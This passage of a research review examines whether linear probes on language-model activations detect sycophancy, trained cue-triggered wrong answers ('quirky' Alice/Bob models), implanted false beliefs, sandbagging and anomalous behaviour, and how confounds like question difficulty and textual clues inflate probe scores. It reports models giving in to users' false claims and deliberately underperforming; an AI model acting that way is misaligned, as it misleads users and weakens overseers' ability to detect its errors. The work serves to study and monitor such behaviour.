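Ying and colleagues found that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones mostly fail to detect when a model repeats a user's false claim. They trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. A probe trained on sycophantic answers scored above 0.95 on other sycophantic answers, and a probe trained on all the types together also did well.

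In Ying and colleagues' study, the model wrote all the sycophantic answers itself. They first recorded its answer to each question without a suggestion, then added a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option. An answer counted as sycophantic if the model switched from its original answer to the user's.

The researchers paired each sycophantic answer with an honest one to the same question, with the same biography. In the honest case, the user suggested the model's own original answer and the model kept it. The model therefore agreed with the user in every example, so a probe can't use agreement to tell the two cases apart. But it could still succeed by judging whether the user's claim is right, without reading the model's decision to switch.

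Two ways of filtering the data gave similar results. One kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so every sycophantic answer was false. The other kept questions on which the model had been more than 50% confident. Some of those original answers could be wrong and the user's suggestion right, so the label recorded a change of answer rather than a false answer. The results may be similar only because most of the confident answers were correct.

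The truth probes may have failed because their training examples were complete statements, whereas a sycophantic answer was a letter that referred back to one of four options. The model may also have been persuaded. A user with a doctorate in the subject gives it some reason to reconsider, and if the model now treats the user's answer as true, a good truth probe should rate that answer as true. Ying and colleagues call these answers lies, but the AUROC of 0.55 doesn't show whether the model lied or changed its mind.

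The probe trained on sycophantic answers doesn't settle this either, since it might detect the mismatch between the user's claim and the model's original answer. But its high score shows that the activations contain a signal that the truth probes missed.

Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make the problem worse. In a comparison that left out the ethics statements, truth probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the original versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 in the chat version of the larger model and 0.59 in that of the smaller one. Two Qwen models showed a similar decline, but only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

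A different choice of target would make use of resistant cases. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes predict the logarithm of

P(correct answer) / P(user's wrong answer)

from points within a model's written reasoning. The value is positive when the model favours the correct answer and negative when it favours the user's. A probe that reads only which answer the user suggested can't predict this ratio well, because the same suggestion can produce either sign. The wording of the reasoning can still give the outcome away, and for some Qwen models, predictors that used only the text did about as well as the probes on all but the stronger cases.

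### Replies the model did not write

Some researchers write the sycophantic reply themselves, which lets them create as many examples as they need. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, did this to study how probes improve with larger models and more training labels. They produced more than 1.4 million sycophancy examples from a database of facts. In one format, the user names someone's political party but sounds unsure, and the assistant replies "Yes, that's right." Others include one where a professor states a view and one where the user is upset after arguing with a relative.

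Each example has a partner that differs only in whether the user's claim is true. The reply is identical in both, so a probe can't get the label from its wording. This control is useful, but it also makes y equal c in every example, so the label is just whether c is false. A probe could therefore get a perfect score from the truth of the user's claim alone.

Such a probe might detect sycophancy poorly. If a user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it, the probe could flag the correction as sycophantic, because nothing in the training data would have trained it to distinguish correction from agreement. Adding examples in which the assistant disagrees would test for this.

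The main experiments gave finished replies to base models, which have not had chat training. The models made no decision, so the data can't show whether a probe reads one. Wu and Wei screened the facts for knowledge using only one small model, which had to judge both the true and the false version of each fact correctly. They expected the larger models to judge those facts correctly too. In this design, a high score shows that a probe can recover whether a claim is true from the model's activations while the model processes text in which someone agrees with the claim.

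*THESIS-MoE* also supplies answers, but varies whether the user states a belief and whether the supplied answer agrees with it. *THESIS-MoE* warns that comparing supplied answers may mix the effect of sycophancy with the effect of the answer itself. The activations for "5" and "6" would differ even if the user had stated no belief. The versions without a stated belief can show how much of the difference comes from the answers alone.

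### Opinions without a correct answer

If a user says that cats are better than dogs, there is no correct answer y\*, so a probe's success can't be explained by its reading y\*. But this also rules out the usual test for sycophancy, which is to check whether the model abandoned a correct answer.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) instead defines sycophancy as a change of position. In the opinion conversations, the user expresses a strong view, the assistant takes a neutral position, and the user pushes back. The assistant is sycophantic if it then endorses the user's view. In the factual conversations, the assistant first corrects a false claim and is sycophantic if it later accepts that claim. Another model wrote the opening exchange, but the model under study wrote the final reply.

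This design includes cases where the model gives in to the user and cases where it keeps its answer. Both contain the user's claim and the pushback, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting them. The table shows AUROCs for probes trained and tested on each kind of conversation.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
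| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In the factual conversations, giving way to the user makes the reply false and holding firm keeps it true, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the reply is true. Detecting truth can't explain the scores of 0.93 and 0.92 on opinions. It also can't explain most of the Gemma factual probe's success, because that probe scored 0.91 on opinions. The equivalent Llama probe scored only 0.61 on opinions, so it may mostly detect truth, or it may rely on some other feature of the factual conversations.

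Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy similarly and Llama represents them more separately. The steering directions for the two kinds support this, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

However, none of these probes predicts the model's choice, because they read the hidden state after the final reply. By then, a phrase such as "you're right" may already have revealed the outcome, so removing such phrases would be a useful control. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-5 judged whether each reply gave in to the user, and a human annotator agreed with it on 88 of 100 sampled replies.

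In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) identifies sycophancy on opinions by presenting the model with both sides of a topic. Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often when the user said the reverse, so it seems to have had a stable preference rather than deferring to the user. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs, it usually agreed with both sides.

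Buchan also read the hidden state before the model replied. A classifier trained on some topics predicted agreement on others with an AUROC of 0.81 at layer 8, the best of the three layers tested. The classifier couldn't have used the finished reply, but it may have relied partly on whether the statements were true. The 25 topics included factual ones, such as whether the Earth is flat, on which the model accepted true statements and rejected false ones. Testing the classifier only on matters of taste would rule out that explanation.

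Steering away from agreement reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with correct factual statements by 14%. Vennemeyer and colleagues' sycophancy direction had less effect on genuine agreement, possibly because they contrasted sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement, whereas Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement.

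## Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

Researchers can fine-tune a model (continue its training on a small new dataset) to make a certain kind of mistake whenever a cue appears, rather than have a user suggest wrong answers. The cue can be a word unrelated to the question.

Natural mistakes are scarce, tend to occur on hard questions and often follow no obvious rule. Researchers can train a model to make errors on any question, and they know each wrong answer in advance because they chose the rule. They can also ask the same question with and without the cue, so difficulty can't explain a difference between the two cases.

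### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 with "quirky models". They trained these models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". They built twelve sets of two-option questions and labeled every question with both the correct answer and Bob's answer.

| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
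| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's largest city? |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it in the eastern hemisphere? |
| Population | Does this city have over 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| SciQ | Is this the answer to a science question? | Does it appear in the accompanying passage? |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? |
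| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a negation, such as "not"? |
| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Is the first name right? |
| Five arithmetic sets | Is this result correct? | Is it the true result with 1 added to its first digit? |

Bob is often right. For example, Tokyo is both northern and eastern, so Alice and Bob give the same answer. The researchers didn't reverse the correct answers because they wanted the mistakes to be somewhat plausible.

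They also ranked the questions by difficulty, calling the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. They ranked sums as harder if the smaller of the two numbers was larger, and questions about cities as harder if the city was smaller. For three datasets, they ranked the questions by how badly a family of older models did on them.

The researchers fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 quirky models. They mainly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

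### One sum under two names

For the sum 327 + 471, the correct total is 798, and Bob's rule gives 898. The prompt contains a proposed total and a name, and the model answers "True" or "False". The table shows what three perfect probes would output if the model had fully learned what it was trained to do.

| Proposed total | Name | Reader of the truth | Reader of the output | Reader of the name |
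|---|---|---|---|---|
| 798 | Alice | True | True | Alice |
| 898 | Alice | False | False | Alice |
| 798 | Bob | True | False | Bob |
| 898 | Bob | False | True | Bob |
| 748 | Bob | False | False | Bob |

Alice's prompts can't distinguish a probe that reads the correct answer from one that reads the model's output, but Bob's prompts with the totals 798 and 898 can. Measured against the correct answer on those two prompts, the correct-answer probe has an AUROC of 1 and the output probe has an AUROC of 0. A probe that reads the name gives both prompts the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The total 748 can't distinguish the correct-answer probe from the output probe because it is wrong under both Alice's and Bob's rules.

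### From easy, truthful cases to hard, untruthful ones

In their most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions but want to know when it is wrong on hard ones.

The researchers had to choose a layer without looking at Bob's prompts. They took the earliest layer ℓ that satisfied

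AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC of any layer − 0.5)

where both AUROCs come from held-out questions of the same kind as the training questions. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

recovered gap = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. Both probes use the model's final layer. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87.

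Some of the probes read contrast pairs, which are two copies of a prompt, one ending in each possible answer. Linear discriminant analysis is a linear probe that accounts for how activations vary within each class. CCS and CRC look for a direction that separates statements from their negations, and need labels only to decide which end of that direction means "true".

| Probing method | Gap recovered, Alice to Bob | Gap recovered, Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
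|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Mass-mean on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Mass-mean | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| CRC | 66% | 54% |

The best method's 75% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79. The floor is close to 0.5 rather than 0 because these averages include questions on which Alice and Bob agree. The averages therefore don't directly show how often a probe matched the truth rather than the model's output. But when the researchers scored only the questions on which Alice and Bob disagree, probes trained on Alice's prompts at all difficulties still mostly matched the truth.

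Probes in middle layers usually matched the truth, while those in later layers sometimes matched the output. The truth was still readable in the final layer, where a probe trained on correct answers to Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The late probes trained on Alice's prompts had picked up a signal that changed with the name, although another signal for the truth was available. Jayabahu found the same pattern in the ally-and-rival game, where probes trained on ally trials read the true bit perfectly in earlier layers but reversed it in later ones.

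Probes trained on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts also tended to predict Bob's answers when tested on Alice's prompts. This suggests that the models represent both answers whichever name appears. But several of Bob's rules depend on simple features of the text, such as whether it contains "not". A probe could read these features from any model that processes the sentence, so the arithmetic rules provide better evidence that the model works out Bob's answer even when the prompt names Alice.

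### A replication on a recurrent network

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment with Mamba, a modern recurrent network, and a transformer of similar size. Mass-mean probes trained on Alice's easy questions had an average AUROC of 0.78 on Bob's hard ones in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer.

Results differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On capitals, Mamba's output had an AUROC of 0.91 against the truth under both names, so the model had barely learned to answer wrongly for Bob. On modular addition, the output reached only 0.59 even for Alice, and the probe scored 0.49 for Bob, as expected if the model couldn't do the problems. The most useful datasets are the ones where Mamba answered well for Alice and badly for Bob.

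| Dataset (hard questions) | Output for Alice | Output for Bob | Mass-mean probe for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Subtraction | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

All these AUROCs are computed against the correct answer. A probe that read the model's output would have scored well below 0.5 for Bob, so these probes were reading something closer to the truth.

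### Extra names make detection harder

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model was answering as Bob, without any examples of Bob's prompts. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case was from that pattern. These distances distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of about 0.95.

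But a detector could achieve this by flagging prompts that lacked the word "Alice". To make that harder, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 16 names for truthful prompts and 16 for untruthful ones in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained the detectors on prompts with four of the truthful names, then tested them on prompts with the other twelve truthful names and twelve of the untruthful ones.

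Detection on Mistral 7B improved only on modular addition. On every other dataset it stayed the same or got worse, often much worse. Detectors built from probe outputs also got worse, as EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, had reported in an earlier post. The group had expected a good probe to ignore the name. The drop is consistent with the original detectors relying on "Alice", but unfamiliar names may also make truthful test cases look unusual.

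Even the successful detectors didn't specifically detect errors. The best one for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.964 on questions where the two rules give different answers and 0.926 on questions where they give the same answer. When the rules agree, the name doesn't change the answer the model should give, so the detector must have been responding to the way the model was operating or to some trace of the name.

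The detectors did worse on Llama 3.1 8B. Their average AUROCs were 0.89 to 0.97 on the arithmetic datasets but only 0.49 on population and 0.53 on sentiment, even though the model had learned Bob's rule for both. On some other datasets, the model never learned to treat the names differently, so there was nothing to detect. Researchers studying trained errors therefore have to check the model's behaviour before interpreting a failed probe.

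These results don't overturn the transfer test, which measures whether a probe can tell true statements from false ones when all of them have Bob's name. A probe that reads only the name can't do this.

### Are trained errors like natural ones?

Fine-tuning may leave a model's original computation intact and add a small change in the late layers that makes the answer wrong. A probe would then easily find the correct answer in the middle layers, but this would be little evidence about ordinary mistakes, in which the model may never have worked out the correct answer.

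Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, provide evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's answers without removing its original ability. They took small transformers with known abilities, such as counting how often a given symbol appears in a string, and fine-tuned them on related tasks. The models usually kept the old ability and learned a minimal change on top of it, which the researchers call a wrapper and could often locate in the second half of the model. Removing a few weights or neurons brought the old behaviour back, and a linear probe could still read the answer the original model would have given. The tasks were artificial, but experiments on models trained on simple stories supported the same conclusion.

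The quirky models' training makes this outcome especially likely. Fine-tuning rewards correct answers to Alice's prompts throughout, so the model has to keep its ability to find them. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA reduced the gap recovered from 76% to 69% for the best probing method and from 68% to 57% for mass-mean probes. This made the truth somewhat harder to read but didn't remove it. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural processing, and that the two characters' answers didn't have to share space with much other knowledge.

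A late correction doesn't have to act on the signal that a probe reads. In Jayabahu's game, steering the Gemma model that always lied to rivals along the direction of an accurate truth probe produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. Changing the model's internal record of the true bit should have changed what it told a rival, so the probe may have been reading a copy of the bit that the model didn't use.

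Other kinds of training can do more to change how a model represents the truth. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The training included no cue for when to use the claim and no reward for keeping the correct version. Afterwards, linear probes often could not distinguish plausible false claims from genuine knowledge, though they could still distinguish blatant ones, such as a false law of gravity. When the researchers put the false claims in the prompt instead, the claims remained distinguishable from genuine knowledge in the model's activations.

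A probe that reads the truth in a quirky model might therefore fail on an error that the model had absorbed from many documents. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the absence of Alice, the supporting detail or the amount of text matters most. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that could help separate these factors. The researchers fine-tuned a model on documents about many false facts, labelling each document with the fact it supported, so that the model would later believe any new fact placed in the same label. The method came close to training on each fact separately in some tests and fell short in others, but the rate of belief kept rising as the number of training facts grew. A reliable version would give researchers more deeply absorbed errors that they could still switch on and off.

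When models make mistakes they weren't trained to make, they may sometimes also shift away from the correct answer in their late layers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Yet linear probes recovered the correct count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, and the researchers report that probes could still read it when the model answered wrongly. In the final layers, the model's wrong answer gained probability relative to the correct one.

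Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the count and then suppress it. But the probes may have done the counting, since each was trained on thousands of labelled words to count a single letter. Testing on new words rules out memorisation but not this possibility. The late rise of the wrong answer would also be expected if the model never counted and simply gave its usual answer, which for Qwen2.5-3B was nearly always 1.

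Addition would allow a more direct comparison, because Gemma's natural mistakes on three-digit sums almost always change the first digit, as Bob's rule does. Researchers could fine-tune Gemma to write Bob's totals on cue, then use one frozen probe to read the correct first digit in both kinds of error, on sums of similar difficulty. If the probe did much better on the trained errors, its accuracy on quirky models would be a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary mistakes.

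## Holding the question fixed and comparing outside predictors

A probe that predicts a model's wrong answers may still not be reading the model's choice, because wrong answers are partly predictable from the question. If one wrong option is tempting, a probe can learn what tempting options look like and predict the one the model picks, even if the hidden state contains no information about the choice. This could inflate the score of any probe tested on a model's errors. The addition probes that recovered most of Gemma's wrong digits could be affected too, if certain sums tend to produce certain mistakes.

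Different models often choose the same wrong option. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set of 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against 12.7% by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

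These rates make a high score on the errors less impressive. The invented Probe 2 matched 77% of a model's wrong answers, but on questions like the Colombian ones, a predictor that always named the most tempting wrong option might match as many.

Truth probes on different models also tend to fail on the same items. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accepted the same false claims. The correlation between the two models' errors averaged 0.25 for their outputs and 0.28 for probes on their activations. A probe's mistakes therefore depend on the claim as well as the model.

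Researchers can deal with this problem by comparing several answers that a model gave to the same question. They can also compare the probe with predictors that don't use that model's activations, such as a classifier that reads the text or a probe on a different model.

### What the question alone can predict

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why the first kind of comparison works. When a probe predicts whether an answer will be right, its AUROC depends on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In some pairs both answers are to the same question, and in others they are to different questions, so the AUROC is a weighted average:

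AUROC = λ·AUROC_within + (1 − λ)·AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A predictor that uses only the question gives every answer to the same question the same score, so those pairs are ties and AUROC_within is exactly 0.5. If researchers collect only one answer per question, λ is 0, and even a high overall AUROC can't show whether the probe has any information about the particular attempt.

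Problem difficulty alone can produce a very high AUROC. Bulut took 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and predicted whether each was right from the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. This predictor doesn't use the text of the problem or the solution, and for most problems it had only one other attempt to use, but its AUROC was 0.873. On 64 difficult science questions that another model had answered 256 times each, the same method reached 0.917.

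Bulut then reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a solution. The data were 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems by a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Four tokens into the solution, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. Within the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its AUROC was 0.496, about chance, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. Nearly all of the probe's predictive power across problems therefore came from differences in their difficulty.

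A probe trained across problems might miss a weaker signal about the attempt. To check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state from the hidden state of each attempt at it and trained a new probe on the differences. Within problems, this probe scored 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32. In a separate analysis, the early signal was concentrated in three of the 22 problems. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

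The same logic applies to a probe that predicts which option the model will choose. If two answers to the same question end in different options, a probe that reads only the question makes the same prediction for both, so it can match at most one. Over many such pairs, it can match at most half of the answers.

However, this comparison can't work at the end of the prompt, because the model's hidden state there is the same for every answer it samples. The answers differ only because of random choices made afterwards. Researchers therefore have to read the hidden state after the model has written some text, or vary the prompt. Once the model has written different words, a probe may just be reading those words, so the comparison also needs a predictor that is given only the text.

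### Two answers to one logic question

Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies both kinds of comparison to Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. In each question, the model reads some short facts and if-then rules, then has to label a further statement as true, false or unknown. For example, if it is not raining, and it always rains when the valve is not closed, then the valve must be closed.

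Kirin sampled four answers to each of 599 questions. The probes read hidden states from three layers on each of the four loops, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. Kirin kept only answers in which an automatic detector found no conclusion stated in those 48 tokens.

One probe learned to predict which of the three options the model would eventually give. On 155 answers that turned out to be wrong, it picked:

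- the correct option 69.7% of the time (95% interval 61.6% to 77.6%);
- the model's own option 17.4% of the time (10.8% to 24.7%);
- the remaining option 12.9% of the time.

The probe's training labels were the model's answers, yet when the model was wrong, the probe chose the correct option four times as often as the model's. In the 47 of these cases where the probe missed the correct option, it picked the model's option 27 times, or 57%. Guessing between the two wrong options would match the model's choice half the time, so even in these cases the probe wasn't clearly detecting that choice.

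The comparison within questions gave a similar result. In 214 pairs of answers, from 110 questions, the model chose different options for the same question. The probe followed each answer's own option 54% of the time (interval 47.4% to 61.3%), which is not distinguishable from chance. This is direct evidence that a probe trained to predict a model's output can be reading the correct answer instead.

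This result isn't evidence that the model's choice was unreadable. About 88% of the answers that Kirin could grade were right, so the probe could fit most of its training labels by learning the correct option. The model may also not have chosen an option after only 48 tokens, which would have left the probe no choice to read. The interval is also consistent with a weak signal. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or subtracting each question's average hidden state as Bulut did, would give a better chance of detecting the model's choice.

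### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Another of Kirin's probes, which predicted whether the answer would be right, did better when comparing answers to the same question. On the same 599 questions, it scored the right answer above the wrong one in 68% of 209 pairs (interval 60% to 76%). These pairs are nearly the same kind as before, because a right and a wrong answer to one question must give different options.

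Kirin repeated the test on 1,164 new questions that needed three or four steps of deduction. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs from questions it hadn't been trained on, compared with 52% for a baseline that used facts about the question and the model's confidence in its tokens. Across all 237 pairs, each scored by a probe that hadn't been trained on that question, the right answer ranked higher in 71%.

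The hidden states therefore carried some information about the particular attempt, even though the other probe couldn't predict which option it would end in. The two results are compatible if the signal is about how the model is working. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the conclusion came earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. Kirin suggests that the model may be hurrying towards a wrong answer. Signs of hurry would help predict an error without indicating which wrong option the model will choose.

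The same signs were visible in the text. Kirin trained three classifiers on the prompt and the same 48 tokens, but not the hidden states. On the 73 pairs, they compared with the probe as follows.

| Predictor | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 74% |
| Classifier based on word and character frequencies | 75% |
| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify text | 72% |
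| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62% |

With so few pairs, the differences among the top three mean little. But the frequency classifier's result shows that the probe didn't need to detect anything hidden. If Kirin had tried only the Qwen classifier, the probe would have seemed to have an advantage over the text.

Difficulty explained much of the probe's success across questions. On the first set, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, while the model's confidence in its tokens gave only 0.515. But the number of deduction steps and the prompt length alone gave 0.686. On the second set, the hidden states scored 0.683 and the baseline 0.681. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The baseline was unusually strong because it included the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question. Kirin included it because the hidden states also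 contain that information.

Other tests have not yet confirmed the within-question result. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly (interval 45% to 61%). On a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly (interval 46% to 67%). Both intervals include chance (50%), but also accuracies high enough to be useful. These models all belong to one family and have at most 2.6 billion parameters, so the option probe's low score may not apply to larger or more conventional models.

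### Reading a different model

An outside predictor can also be a probe on another model. If a probe on Llama's hidden states is as accurate as one on Gemma's at predicting whether Gemma will answer a question correctly, the probe on Gemma may only be reading properties of the question.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and later added Qwen-3-32B. They gave each question to all the models and recorded the hidden states at the question's last token, before the model answered. They then trained probes to predict whether each model would answer correctly, one on that model's own hidden states and others on the other models' states.

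The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe on Llama can therefore predict Gemma's success by predicting Llama's. The researchers trained the probes on all questions, but to remove this shortcut, they also scored them separately on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

The table shows the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, using the best layer. Each range covers the four target models, and a positive number means the target's own hidden states worked better.

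| Dataset | All questions | Questions where the two models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | −0.011 to +0.011 | +0.005 to +0.065 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | −0.007 to +0.031 | +0.012 to +0.081 |
| HotPotQA (facts) | −0.012 to +0.024 | +0.031 to +0.045 |
| MATH (mathematics) | −0.016 to +0.004 | −0.007 to +0.011 |
| GSM1K (mathematics) | −0.029 to −0.009 | −0.145 to +0.015 |

The target model's own states gave no consistent advantage over the full set of questions. On the questions where the models differed, those states gave a small advantage for facts and none for mathematics. The large negative figures for GSM1K come from small samples, since each pair of the smaller models differed on only 142 to 216 questions.

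Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of whether they will get a fact right, meaning information that an outside observer can't recover. The model's advantage over an outside observer appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and grew in later layers. This would fit a signal that depends on whether the model retrieves the fact. A mathematics problem, by contrast, may be hard for every model for the same reasons.

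But the privileged signal is weak. The paper also gives each difference as a percentage of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, so the AUROCs can be calculated. For the three smaller models, the target's own probe scored only about 0.53 to 0.59 on the factual questions where the models differed. On the full TriviaQA set, Gemma's own probe scored about 0.78, so most of the information it read there is also available from other models' states.

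Choosing questions on which the models differ may also exaggerate the advantage. During training, a sign that Llama would succeed was usually a sign that Gemma would too, but on the selected questions Llama's success always means that Gemma failed. An outside probe that had learned to predict Gemma's success from such signs in Llama's states would now tend to predict the wrong outcome. These errors would still be evidence that Llama's states contain information about Llama in particular, but they would account for part of the measured gap.

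Much of the remaining signal comes from the topic. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, put them in a sentence beginning "This text discusses", and trained new probes on the hidden states for that sentence. On the factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. They kept 76% of it on MATH but none of it on GSM1K, where a phrase like "savings account" is a poor guide to how hard the sum is.

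*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested for privileged access by training whole models instead of probes. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. So a model might not use privileged information when it predicts its own behaviour, but a probe might still find some in its activations.

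All of these tests are about whether the model will be right or how it will behave in general, not which wrong answer it will give. To predict which wrong answer it will give, researchers could use the same design, training one probe on the target's hidden states and another on a different model's, both to predict the option the target will choose. They could then score both probes on questions where the two models gave different wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' four-option data, that would be about 40% of the questions that both models got wrong. If the target's own probe did clearly better there, a wrong option that every model tends to choose couldn't explain the probe's success.

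### Removing clues from the input

Researchers can compare a probe with a predictor that uses a certain clue, or they can remove the clue from what the probe reads. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does both for prompt length. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, the researcher fitted a straight line predicting that number from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. This left the part of the hidden state that the straight line couldn't predict.

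A probe on the remainder predicted whether the model's program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.842, down from 0.881. More flexible models using only prompt length did no better than the simple one's 0.657, so length accounts for little of the result. Task difficulty could still account for much of it. The 444 programming tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the probe was given only one attempt at each, so the study couldn't compare attempts at the same task. It also covers only one model, Qwen3-4B.

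*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used a stricter baseline that included question category. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 62% across categories. Hidden states improved on the best baseline by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper argues that we shouldn't expect more, because whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model need not represent whether its answer is correct. But the model itself determines whether it refuses, so the late hidden states that produce the refusal must encode it.

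The same argument applies to the model's choice of answer, although an early hidden state may not contain that choice yet. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies whether a model will intervene or stay silent. Its probes beat a classifier of the input text only modestly before the model had reasoned, but by a wide margin afterward. The early probe scores alone would have been weak evidence that the model had already decided.

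Clues in the text can be much more obvious than length. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) examined probes for sycophancy, bias, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The system prompt or the model's reasoning often states the behaviour openly. Filtering out the tokens that state it lowered the probes' AUROCs by 0.08 to 0.38.

They also trained models to behave in these ways without ever mentioning it. Compared with the unfiltered tests, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.58 for bias and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. Training may have changed the models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the missing words caused the whole drop. But filtering the text and training the models to stay silent both reduced the scores, so the text probably played a large part.

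*The Illusion of Intent*, also from ICML 2026, reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most telling words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, so the probes almost always ranked harmless requests above malicious ones, possibly because the removal left a new pattern that they associated with the wrong class.

### Predicting an answer without predicting the error

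Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained one probe to predict a model's answers and another to predict its errors, and only the first succeeded. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to explain itself before answering and read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at layer 18 of 32. A linear probe on that state predicted the answer the model would give after its explanation. The probe beat chance on all eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and on ARC it matched the model's answer 88% of the time.

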